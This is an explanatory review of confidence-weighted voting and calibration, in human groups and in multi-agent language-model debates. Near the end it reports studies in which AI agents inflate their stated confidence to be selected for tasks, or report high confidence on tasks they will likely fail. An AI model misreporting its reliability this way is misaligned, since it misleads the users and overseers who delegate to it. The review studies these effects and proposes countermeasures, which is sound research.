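When members of a group disagree, their stated confidence can determine how much each opinion counts. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) sets out the best way to combine their answers if they judge independently and state their confidence accurately. We can use this rule to work out when exaggerated confidence will lead a group to the wrong answer.

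### Adding log-odds

Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y, which are equally likely beforehand. A member who is right with probability $c$ has odds of $c/(1-c)$ of being right. The odds of independent judges multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each opinion therefore gets a weight equal to its log-odds:

$$w_i = \log\frac{c_i}{1-c_i} \qquad L = \sum_i w_i y_i$$

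Here $y_i$ is +1 for a member who favours X and −1 for one who favours Y. The group should choose X if $L$ is positive and Y if it is negative, and that choice is right with probability $1/(1+e^{-|L|})$. An opinion held with 50% confidence has a weight of zero, one held with 70% has 0.85, and one held with 95% has 2.94. A single 95% opinion counts for about as much as three and a half opinions at 70%.

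Suppose two members favour X and say they are 70% sure, and each is right 70% of the time when they say that. A third favours Y and says she is 95% sure, but she is right only 60% of the time when she says that.

| Confidence used for the third member | Weight for X | Weight for Y | Group's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, as she states it | 1.69 | 2.94 | Y, at 78% |
| 60%, her true accuracy | 1.69 | 0.41 | X, at 78% |

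If the group accepts her stated confidence as accurate, it becomes as sure of Y as it should have been of X. Its choice switches from X to Y once her stated confidence passes about 84%.

If each member's stated confidence is the same on every question, the group always follows the third member and is right 60% of the time. That makes it less accurate than either of the other two, who would each be right 70% of the time alone. With the correct weights, the group would follow the majority and be right 74% of the time, as it would with a simple vote that ignores confidence.

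### Equal and unequal exaggeration

If every member multiplies their log-odds by the same factor $k > 1$, the sum $L$ becomes $kL$. Its sign doesn't change, so the group makes the same choice but with too much certainty. For example, when $k$ is 2, a calibrated 70% becomes 84% and a calibrated 60% becomes 69%. Two members at 70% for X and one at 60% against it would then give X a probability of 93% instead of 78%. Anyone who relies on the 93% will check the group's answers too rarely.

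Exaggeration can change the group's choice only if some members exaggerate more than others. The third member in the first example multiplied her log-odds by about 7, while her colleagues didn't exaggerate. A factor of just over 4 would have changed the group's answer.

If X and Y start out equally likely, multiplying every member's log-odds by the same factor doesn't change which one the group favours, but adding the same number of percentage points can. Suppose two members favour X at an honest 60% and one favours Y at an honest 70%. Y wins narrowly, with combined odds of 2.33 against 2.25. If all three add 20 points, they state 80%, 80% and 90%, and X wins with odds of 16 against 9, so agents that are all overconfident by 20 points can reach the wrong answer as a result. If the group had earlier evidence for Y, even multiplying the log-odds equally could change the answer, because the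 members' exaggerated opinions could outweigh that evidence.

### Evidence counted twice

The rule also fails when members make the same mistakes. Meyen and colleagues give the example of radiologists who all read the same X-ray. A poor image can mislead all of them, and in the worst case several opinions contain no more information than one.

Suppose the two members who favour X at 70% both rely on the same report, and a third has separate evidence that justifies 75% confidence in Y. Combining all three opinions as if they were independent gives X at 64%, but counting the shared report only once gives Y at 56%. The group therefore chooses the less likely answer even though every member is honest and well calibrated.

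Shared evidence also makes agreement look more convincing than it is. When five judges each favour X at 70%, the group should be nearly 99% sure if their evidence is independent, but only 70% sure if they all have the same evidence. Copies of one language model that answer the same question are probably somewhere in between. Their answers overlap even more once they have read one another's, because an agent that adopts a peer's answer and says it is 90% sure may be repeating evidence the group has already counted.

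### How well people combine confidence

Meyen and colleagues compared the rule with the decisions of seven groups of three students. Each student saw a different rapid series of 11 to 13 red and blue disks. They had to judge whether the disks came from a fair coin or from one that produced red 60% of the time. The same coin produced all three series, so each student had independent evidence about it. Earlier research had found that people were well calibrated on this task.

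After discussion, the groups were about as accurate as the log-odds rule, which did better than a simple majority vote. They weighted members somewhat more equally than the rule does, and they were less confident in their decisions than the rule implied they should be. Equal weighting wastes information when members' confidence is accurate, but it limits the damage one overconfident member can do. The experiment had only 21 students, so it is better evidence that people can use confidence well than of how closely groups usually match the rule.

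In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested pairs of people on a visual task. Two displays appeared briefly, and one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person said which display contained the patch, and if they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer. Fifteen pairs whose members were about equally good at the task did better together than their better member did alone.

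Eleven other pairs also outperformed their better member without learning which answers were right. Another 14 pairs learned the right answers but could exchange only their choices, and they did not outperform their better member. Pairs therefore benefited from talking, and a model in which they shared their confidence fitted the results well.

In that model, a pair's sensitivity to differences in contrast depends on the sensitivities $s_1$ and $s_2$ of its members:

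$$s_{pair} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The pair's sensitivity is the sum of the two members' sensitivities divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The sum is the information they contribute, and the $\sqrt{2}$ reflects the combined noise in their confidence. If one person's sensitivity is 1 and the other's is 0.8, the pair's is 1.27. If the weaker person's is 0.3, the pair's is only 0.92, so the stronger person would do better alone. The pair outperforms its stronger member only when the weaker member is more than $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 41%, as sensitive.

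Bahrami and colleagues tested this prediction by secretly adding noise to one person's display on some trials. The pairs then no longer reliably beat their better member, and they did worse than that member in most cases where one person was less than 40% as sensitive as the other. Under the log-odds rule, an honest judge who sees almost nothing would state about 50% and do little harm. In the confidence-sharing model, a strong viewer feels sure more often because the signal is clearer, but chance fluctuations affect both people's confidence equally. A weak viewer therefore sometimes feels sure after seeing almost nothing, and this overconfidence can outweigh a better partner's judgment.

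Discussion can partly correct for miscalibrated confidence. *Does interaction matter?* found that discussion was as accurate as simply taking the more confident partner's answer when partners were about equally reliable, but more accurate when they were not, as people took account of how credible each other's confidence was.

### When the more confident person is wrong

The benefit for pairs doesn't require conversation. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had people work alone on a version of the same visual task. He adjusted their confidence ratings so that everyone had the same average, then paired them for analysis and took the more confident person's answer to each question. This method was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Choosing the most confident of three people raised accuracy to 71.9%.

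Koriat then looked at comparisons of lines and shapes that included many misleading pairs, on which most people chose the wrong answer.

| Whose answers count | Right when most people were right | Right when most people were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The better member of each pair | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| The more confident person on each question | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| The less confident person on each question | not given for both tasks together | 31.9% |

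Koriat proposes that people draw on similar clues and feel sure when most of their clues point the same way. They are therefore more confident in the popular answer, which is usually right. When two people disagree about whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, the more confident one is more likely to be right. But the more confident one is more likely to be wrong about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, because the popular answer is Sydney.

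Most of the errors on the misleading questions came from the questions themselves, since even the better members got almost three quarters of them wrong. Picking one of the two people at random would have been right 25.9% of the time, so choosing by confidence lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points. Reducing everyone's confidence by the same factor would not help, because the same person would still be more confident. Knowing which questions were misleading would help, but a group that knew this would have little need to compare confidence.

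### Confident members in real discussions

Confident people can also sway a group that talks before it decides. Zarnoth and Sniezek studied this influence in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making* (1997). Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil provide large-scale evidence of it in *When Confidence and Competence Collide* (2017), using an online game that teams played nearly 12,600 times. Each player explored street-level images, guessed the location, and said how precise the guess was, from "Could be anywhere" to knowing the region. The team then chatted and agreed on a single guess.

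More confident players had more influence on the team's guess even when their guesses were no more accurate than their team-mates'. If the most accurate player was less confident than the least accurate one, the team generally did worse than teams with the same mix of accuracy whose members judged their own accuracy correctly. This comparison helps to separate the effect of confidence from that of competence. However, Fu and colleagues did not assign confidence at random, and more confident players also suggested more ideas, so some of their influence may have come from talking more.

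### Matching a partner's confidence

When one partner exaggerates their confidence more than the other, the two can reduce the difference by adjusting to each other. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this by Bang and colleagues (2017). Each person answered alone and then saw their partner's answer and confidence, and a computer chose the more confident answer for the pair. The partners' confidence ratings became more alike than those of people who worked in isolation.

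Confidence matching gave the best results when partners had similar ability, because it stopped a habitually bold person from winning every disagreement. It helped less when their abilities differed. For example, if one partner is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, but both learn to report 75% confidence, they might settle disagreements with a coin toss. They would then be right 75% of the time, 15 percentage points less than if they had followed the better partner. If each partner were right 75% of the time, a coin toss would be as accurate as following either one.

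When people match each other's confidence, they may change only the confidence they state, or they may also change how sure they feel. *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* used information-seeking as a measure of private confidence. Without feedback, people changed both their stated confidence and how much information they sought. When they had feedback and had to make joint decisions, they changed only their stated confidence.

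Blanchard and colleagues tested confidence matching with 105 pairs who answered general knowledge questions. Partners' confidence converged quickly whether they talked or only saw each other's answers and ratings, but this convergence predicted better answers only when they couldn't talk. Talking led to the most accurate answers overall, and matching did not explain that gain. Earlier work had found that the less confident partner's confidence tends to rise more than the more confident partner's falls, so a pair can become surer without learning anything. Blanchard and colleagues cite Zarnoth and Sniezek among those who found that working in pairs or small groups can raise confidence, along with other studies in which confidence rose but accuracy did not improve.

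### Accuracy lost in agent debates

Agents can also do worse after sharing their answers in a debate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared a majority vote on three agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. They tested ten combinations of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B (listed from most to least able) on common-sense questions, academic questions (MMLU) and school maths problems (GSM8K). Accuracy fell after debate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions.

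| Group | Common sense | Academic questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6% to 74.8% | 81.4% to 82.2% | 94.0% to 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6% to 72.4% | 82.8% to 80.8% | 93.4% to 93.0% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% to 58.6% | 61.6% to 57.8% | 87.6% to 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% to 50.2% | 51.8% to 43.6% | 82.6% to 75.8% |
| One of each model | 66.6% to 65.4% | 57.8% to 63.4% | 86.8% to 90.2% |

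A majority of stronger models therefore did not protect a group with one weaker member. The losses with two GPT-4o mini agents are small enough to be due to chance, but the losses of 7 to 8 points with two Llama agents are more convincing. Groups of three Llama agents also lost 3 to 4 points, so about half of the larger loss would probably have happened without the weaker member.

Wynn and colleagues did not measure or vary confidence, so their study cannot show whether it caused any of these losses. Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer agreed with it. The agents might have been responding to the number of opposing answers or to their peers' reasoning. Telling agents that only correct answers would earn a payoff did not significantly reduce changes from right answers to wrong ones.

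### Why debate can leave average accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why debate often fails to beat a vote. Suppose an agent has a box of 10 tickets, 6 of them for the right answer. It answers by drawing a ticket, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ticket to the box for each. If every agent has the same chance of being right, three of the five answers will be right on average, and the box will have 9 right tickets out of 15, which is still 60%.

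In general, if $A$ of an agent's $T$ tickets are right, its chance of being right is $p = A/T$. After it reads $N$ answers that are each right with probability $p$, the expected chance is

$$\frac{A + Np}{T + N} = \frac{pT + pN}{T + N} = p$$

A single debate can still raise the agent's chance of being right to 73%, if all five answers are right, or lower it to 40%, if all are wrong. But these changes cancel out on average, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale. The proof requires an agent's peers to be right as often as the agent itself on average, which holds when identical agents all read one another's answers.

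The group can still lose accuracy, because the theorem is about each agent's average, not the final vote. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a two-option question, their majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion makes them all adopt the answer of one agent chosen at random, each is still right 60% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls to 60% because the agents now make the same errors.

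In Choi and colleagues' experiments, five agents usually did best when they voted without debating. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests when every agent could read all the others' responses.

| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | After two rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

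Qwen's early losses in average accuracy came almost entirely from simple arithmetic, where two rounds of debate cut its accuracy from 99% to 76%. Its average on the other six tests hardly changed. Llama, by contrast, lost accuracy on five of the seven tests.

The theory also fits some tests better than others. The agents' average accuracy mostly stayed level from round to round, but Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. A neutral random process could produce one such fall, but the decline continued in every round.

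In the theory, each answer adds one ticket however confidently an agent states it, but the ticket model can also show what might happen if confidence changed that number. Suppose an agent with 6 right tickets out of 10 reads the answer of a peer that is right 60% of the time. If every answer adds two tickets, the agent's expected chance of being right stays at 60%. If right answers add two tickets and wrong ones add one, it rises to 61.8%. If wrong answers add two and right ones add one, it falls to 58.2%. As with log-odds, giving every answer more weight does not change average accuracy, but giving extra weight to wrong answers lowers it.

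### Debaters that compete for a judge

Wrong answers are more likely to sound confident when agents have a reason to exaggerate. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models debate whether another model's response contained a mistake. When the debaters defended opposite sides in front of a judge, four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points below their better model working alone. The score, F2, counts missed mistakes more heavily than false alarms.

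Chen and colleagues' theory uses the same sum as the log-odds rule. The judge starts with its own estimate and adds the weight of each debater's message. A judge that knew how much each message was worth could ignore a confident but uninformative one, so at worst the debate would not help. The large losses suggest that the judge gave misleading messages too much weight. The debaters made overconfident claims, but they also invented evidence, and the experiment can't show how much harm each did.

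When two models tried to agree in a debate and one was much better than the other, their joint result was close to the average of their individual results, because the stronger model gave up correct judgments to reach a consensus. This resembles the result for human pairs with unequal eyesight, but the pressure to agree could explain it even if both models were equally confident.

### Networks and self-weighting

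In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, confidence directly affects each agent's answer. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents decide whether 448 claims checked by the website Snopes were true or false. Each agent gave an answer $y$ (0 for true, 1 for false) and a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1, and a program then combined its answer with those of its neighbours:

$$s_i = \frac{\alpha p_i y_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j y_j}{\alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j}$$

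The agent's new answer is "false" if $s_i$ is at least 0.5. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much the agent's current answer counts. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it counts as much as one equally confident neighbour's answer. At $\alpha = 0.75$, it counts as much as three, so an agent with six equally confident neighbours changes its answer only if at least five disagree.

This formula weights answers by confidence instead of by its log-odds. An answer at 95% counts only 1.4 times as much as one at 70%, compared with 3.5 times under the ideal rule. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, two agents at 70% would outvote one at 95%. The formula therefore reduces the influence of an overconfident agent, but also that of an agent whose 95% is justified.

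The table shows GPT-4o's final accuracy when each agent could see two or all six of the others. A single GPT-4o was right 70% of the time.

| Weight on the agent's own answer ($\alpha$) | Two neighbours | Six neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 74% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 79% | 85% |
| 1 | 78% | 80% |
| No confidence scores or self-weighting | 71% | 76% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B also did best with $\alpha$ at 0.75 and were more accurate with six neighbours than with two. A group seems to benefit when its members see more opinions but don't give up their own too easily. The exact differences are uncertain because Han and colleagues say only that standard errors were below 0.09, so a standard error could be almost 9 percentage points. Even with $\alpha$ at 1, the agents read their neighbours' reports before answering again, so they were not independent.

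The version in the last row removed both the confidence scores and the weight on an agent's own answer, so the gap between 76% and 85% can't be attributed to confidence alone. If most agents stated similar confidence, the formula would work much like an ordinary vote, and the voting itself might have helped. A clearer test would keep the formula but give every agent the same confidence.

When one agent collected the others' reports and decided for the group, the result depended mostly on that agent's ability. When GPT-3.5 decided for a branch of GPT-3.5 agents and a branch of GPT-4o agents, the final answer was right 77% of the time. It matched the GPT-3.5 agents' answers 81% of the time and the GPT-4o agents' answers 69% of the time, although the GPT-4o agents were more accurate. Agents of the same model may make the same mistakes, so this doesn't show that GPT-3.5 gave more weight to the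 GPT-3.5 agents' reports, or that confidence played any part.

Groups of GPT-4o agents made more high-confidence errors when the agents had more neighbours and gave less weight to their own answers, even though having more neighbours improved accuracy overall. Han and colleagues describe these as "wrong-but-sure" cascades, in which an early mistake spreads until the agents agree on it. The agents' certainty may have helped the mistake spread, or agreeing may have made them more certain. Either way, someone who saw only the final answers would find a unanimous, confident group and have little reason to suspect an error.

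## Whether calibrated confidence improves group answers

Groups can go wrong when some members overstate their confidence more than others, so several research teams have tried to correct agents' confidence before it affects the group's answer. One earlier method, ReConcile (2023), weighted each model's answer by its stated confidence, rescaled by a fixed rule. Newer methods fit a separate correction to each model or train the models to state their confidence more accurately.

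### Correcting scores before agents share them

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, tested corrected scores in debates between GPT-4o mini and either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. Their method, ConfMAD, works as follows:

1. Each model answers practice questions and scores its confidence from 0 to 100. A program compares the scores with the right answers and fits a curve that converts them into probabilities.
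2. On a new question, each model answers alone. The program converts its score and attaches the result to its answer and reasoning.
3. The models take turns responding to the debate so far, for two rounds. Their instructions tell them to pay special attention to the scores and to examine low-confidence answers further.
4. The system adopts the final answer of the model with the higher corrected score.

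The most reliable correction was Platt scaling, which turns a raw score $s$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-(As+B)})$, with $A$ and $B$ chosen to fit the practice questions. If a model is right 70% of the time when its score is 95 and 40% of the time when its score is 80, the curve turns a score of 90 into about 61%. The correction puts different models on a common scale, but it keeps each model's scores in the same order, so they don't get any better at separating that model's right answers from its wrong ones.

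The baseline was the same debate without scores. It ended in a vote, with a coin toss if the two models disagreed.

| Partner and benchmark | No scores | Stated scores, uncorrected | Stated scores, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, hard arithmetic (BIGGSM) | 62.1% | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama, mixed reasoning (BBH) | 73.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama, academic questions (MMLU) | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
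| Llama, competition maths (MATH) | 69.3% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| Phi-4, hard arithmetic | 69.3% | 70.8% | 73.0% |
| Phi-4, mixed reasoning | 73.8% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| Phi-4, academic questions | 80.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Phi-4, competition maths | 75.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

Sharing scores raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points without the correction and 3.6 points with it. The correction accounts for about a third of the 3.6-point gain, and most of that third comes from the arithmetic benchmark, which had only 400 test questions. Phi-4 working alone scored 76.0% on that benchmark, higher than in any debate.

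Correction mattered more when Lin and Hooi computed confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In one set of debates on academic questions, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 sometimes still disagreed after a round of debate, with one of them right. The right model had the higher raw confidence in only 27 of 99 such cases, so choosing the more confident model would have been less accurate than choosing at random. After correction with Platt scaling, the right model had the higher confidence in 100 of 174 cases, and the system's final accuracy was 83.5% instead of 80.1%.

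ConfMAD chooses by confidence where the baseline tosses a coin. That change alone could have produced a gain, but each model's own final answers also improved. On academic questions, Llama's accuracy at the end of the debate rose from 76.7% to 83.1% with corrected stated confidence scores. The models seem to have used the scores, although the advice to examine doubtful answers might have helped by itself. A debate with the same advice and random scores would test whether the scores themselves helped.

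The baselines don't include a vote on the first answers, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the system would be right if it skipped the debate and took the more confident first answer. On academic questions, GPT-4o mini was right 76.3% of the time alone and Phi-4 78.2%. Exactly one of them was right on about 20% of questions, and in 67% of those cases the right answer had the higher corrected token-probability confidence. The more confident first answer would then be right about 81% of the time, as often as a debate without scores but 3 points less often than a debate with them. On this estimate, corrected scores improved the discussion. The improvement was smaller when all three models debated together.

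### Training agents to state and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues argue that accurate scores are not enough, because agents may ignore them or misread them. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both to state confidence and to respond to it. The first stage rewarded a model according to the confidence $w$ it stated and whether its answer was right ($z = 1$) or wrong ($z = 0$):

$$r = z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w)$$

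An agent that is right 70% of the time scores −0.61 on average if it states 70% confidence and −0.76 if it states 90%, so it scores best by reporting its true accuracy. In the second stage, the models revised their answers after reading their peers' responses, and the researchers rewarded both correct answers and accurate confidence. Some models learned to skip the discussion and print only an answer, so the researchers also rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced", which a model could produce without weighing anyone's confidence.

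Training improved discrimination, which Platt scaling can't do. On hard questions, AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama. The theory behind the method depends on discrimination. The researchers prove that average accuracy in the ticket model rises during a debate if each answer adds tickets in proportion to its confidence and surer answers are more often right.

The other part of the method makes the starting answers more varied. The program samples ten answers from one model and keeps five that include as many different answers as possible, so at least one agent is more likely to start with the right one. Five agents then debate until each has answered five times, and a majority vote decides the final answer. The table averages the results over six benchmarks on school maths, common sense, academic knowledge and science.

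| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote on first answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with a diverse start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Debate with a diverse start and training, but no confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |

A diverse start added 0.7 points over the majority vote for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama, while confidence training added 1.3 and 2.5. The two together did slightly better than confidence training alone for Qwen and no better for Llama. The last row helps separate the effect of confidence from the general benefits of training. The confidence reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama, though Llama did about as well or better without it on school maths.

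These gains are modest given the extra computation. A majority vote needs five answers, while the full method needs about thirty, plus training. The comparison doesn't include a vote over thirty answers or a confidence-weighted vote on the trained models' first answers. Training to state confidence also made each model about 1 point more accurate on hard questions, which could explain some of the advantage over a vote by untrained copies.

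### Deciding which revisions to keep

Agents often abandon right answers during a debate, so a program could keep their first answers and decide afterwards which revisions to accept. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, call their version confidence-gated fusion:

1. Two models answer separately. A program corrects their confidence with a curve fitted to practice questions.
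2. Each model reads the other's reasoning and answers again, with a new confidence.
3. The program accepts a model's new answer only if the log-odds of its confidence have risen by more than a set threshold. Otherwise it restores the first answer.
4. If the two remaining answers agree, the program adds their log-odds. If they differ, it chooses the surer one and subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger.
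5. It multiplies the result by a discount, because models that have read each other's reasoning no longer have independent evidence.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. One model's confidence rises from 60% to 75%, or by 0.69 in log-odds, so the program keeps its new answer. The other's rises from 70% to 72%, or by 0.10, so the program restores its first answer, with 70% confidence. If the two answers agree, the group's confidence is 87.5% before the discount. The median discount in the experiments, 0.65, lowers this to 78%. With stated confidence, discounting cut the expected calibration error from 0.112 to 0.063.

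Elahi and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models, six on each of five benchmarks, drawn from 14 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the change in F1 compared with the better single model. F1 is an accuracy measure that accounts for errors in each answer category.

| Method | Yes/no questions | Stance (VAST) | Stance (EZStance) | Hate speech | College exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
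| Ordinary debate | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| Debate only when first answers differ | −0.2 | −2.2 | −0.6 | +4.8 | +3.1 |
| Gated fusion with stated confidence | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +3.4 | +3.4 |

Gated fusion avoided the large losses of ordinary debate, but overall it was hardly more accurate than debating only when the models disagreed. It was more clearly useful for identifying which answers to trust. When the researchers discarded the least confident answers first and measured the accuracy of the rest at each stage, gated fusion beat disagreement-only debate by a median of about 2 points.

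A plain majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two models, so Elahi and colleagues compared gated fusion with a weighted vote on the first answers. Gated fusion ranked answers better in all 30 pairs with token-probability confidence and in 28 with stated confidence. But adding and subtracting the log-odds of the first answers, with no debate, did almost as well. The full method's median advantage over this shortcut was 0.08 points with token probabilities, which could be chance, and 0.45 with stated confidence. The way the program combined confidence therefore mattered much more than whether the models had debated. The researchers call the shortcut substantially less effective, but these differences don't support that.

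### Matching words to accuracy

Agents also read one another's wording, and a corrected number may do little good beside a sentence that sounds certain. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, developed a way to change the words:

1. A program estimates the confidence behind a response from its wording, its token probabilities, or how many of 20 sampled responses have the same meaning.
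2. It corrects the average estimate by Platt scaling.
3. It searches a collection of hedging expressions for the five that readers would associate most closely with the corrected confidence.
4. A language model rewrites the response using those expressions.

The researchers tested this on five models, including Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, with questions from three benchmarks. Rewriting based on agreement among the samples reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%. It also worked better than asking a model to hedge or giving the rewriting model the corrected confidence without the list of expressions.

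Yeh and colleagues used three language models instead of human readers to measure how confident each response sounded, which makes the result more relevant to agents than to people. But they rewrote single responses and did not run debates. Better wording would help a group only if agents gave less weight to hedged answers, and the effect of hedging on agents is still uncertain.

### Hiding confidence or skipping the discussion

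If agents can't use confidence well, a designer could hide it. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested this on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Their teams included GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen models. The researchers analyzed 745 debates, controlling for other features of the debates, and found that agents that could see one another's confidence scores identified 2.3 percentage points more of the roles correctly. The 95% interval runs from about −1.0 to 5.6, so hiding the scores may not reduce accuracy, but it's also possible that showing them helps as much as it did in ConfMAD.

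Those scores were uncorrected. The closest test of withholding corrected scores is Lin and Hooi's baseline without scores, which was less accurate in all eight comparisons. The value of showing scores probably depends on how much information they contain. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents' confidence after debate correlated only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, and those above 0.9 about 58% of the time, so rescaling can't make scores like these a useful guide.

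Researchers have also tried hiding other social information. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) reports that removing the labels showing which agent gave each answer left accuracy largely unchanged. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time when agents could see earlier votes, compared with 54.1% when they could not.

Reading peers' assessments before voting can also undo the benefit of having several voters. In *POIROT* (2026), agents tried to identify which of them had caused a failure. When they read one another's self-assessments first, the share of unanimous votes rose from 0–39% to 30–79%, depending on the model and benchmark. In one test with GPT-OSS 120B, the accuracy of individual votes rose from 20% to 36%, but the group's decisions were no more accurate.

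Voting on first answers takes less computation than any debate and often works nearly as well. Batra and colleagues found that debate beat the initial vote by about 1 percentage point in Qwen and Gemma, with no clear gain in Llama. Debating agents were also unanimous on a wrong answer more often than agents that reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

The logic puzzles are an exception. On puzzles with four characters, the agents solved 17% by voting on their first answers and 69% by voting after debate. But they discussed the characters one at a time, which gave them many more chances to reason, and a stronger model could break ties. Agents that worked through the same steps alone might have improved too.

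### Corrections on unfamiliar questions

A fitted correction can fail even on the benchmark it was fitted to. Lin and Hooi also tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence score with the accuracy of practice answers whose scores fell in the same range. On hard arithmetic, with 200 practice questions, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 reached 67.5% accuracy using this method, below the 69.3% they reached without scores. In the 26 cases where they still disagreed after a round of debate and one was right, the right model never had the higher score.

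Debate can also make a calibration correction less accurate. Lin and Hooi fitted their correction curves to the models' first answers. On the practice arithmetic questions, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error in stated confidence to 2 points for GPT-4o mini and 4 points for Llama. After the two models debated the test questions, the error was 23 points.

The best evidence that corrections transfer to other tasks comes from single models. Yeh and colleagues fitted a correction on each of their three benchmarks and applied it to the other two. Calibration improved on average in every combination, by 30% to 62% when they used agreement among samples. They suggest that a correction transfers when a model errs in the same direction on both tasks, so a correction fitted on a task where the model is overconfident could worsen calibration on one where the model is underconfident.

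We found no comparable test of a fitted correction in a group. Lin and Hooi fitted a new correction for each benchmark and left open whether it would transfer, and Elahi and colleagues also fitted theirs separately. Zhu and colleagues tested their trained agents on two science benchmarks not used in training. With a diverse start, the agents beat a majority vote on both. On the harder one, GPQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 29.0% to 35.2%. But Llama reached 35.0% when trained without the confidence reward, so learning to express confidence contributed almost nothing to that gain.

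### Agents that benefit from being chosen

Even a well-calibrated agent may exaggerate if its confidence determines whether it gets work. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that assigns tasks by auction and bases each agent's bid on its corrected confidence and cost. An agent trained to win such auctions could gain by raising its confidence score.

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to this incentive. Groups of six agents, made up of Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed for two places. The researchers kept each agent's answer and evidence the same and changed only what the agent stood to gain. When agents benefited from being selected, their stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a 0-to-1 scale, and 95.8% of those that could benefit from exaggerating raised their scores past the cutoff.

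Rewarding accurate confidence reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. The penalty for exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the benefit of selection arrives all at once. If an agent must exaggerate by $d$ to be chosen, doing so pays whenever

$$b > \eta d^2$$

where $b$ is the benefit of selection and $\eta$ the weight on accuracy. With $\eta$ at 1, an agent that needs to add 0.05 to its score loses only 0.0025 for doing so.

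Zhou and colleagues propose a reward rule that cancels the benefit of being selected, rewards accurate confidence on a random sample of answers, and penalizes agents for displacing better ones. They gave the models a tool that calculated the expected reward for each possible score. With the ordinary accuracy reward, 75.3% of agents crossed the cutoff. The new rule reduced this to 0.8%, and a simpler version without the penalty reduced it to 2.1%. Both rules depend on knowing exactly how much an agent gains from being selected, and near the cutoff, omitting even a small benefit from the calculation can make exaggeration worthwhile again.

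Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) prove in *The Confidence Game* that, without such payments, reputation doesn't guarantee honesty. In their two-period game, an agent earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. If the user believed the agent was always honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

Arghal and colleagues also told a language model its true chance of success on each task, and it still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that this behaviour eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation, and that 71% of this loss comes from information missing from the reports. A correction can lower inflated scores, but it can't separate easy tasks from hard ones if an agent reports "90%" for both.
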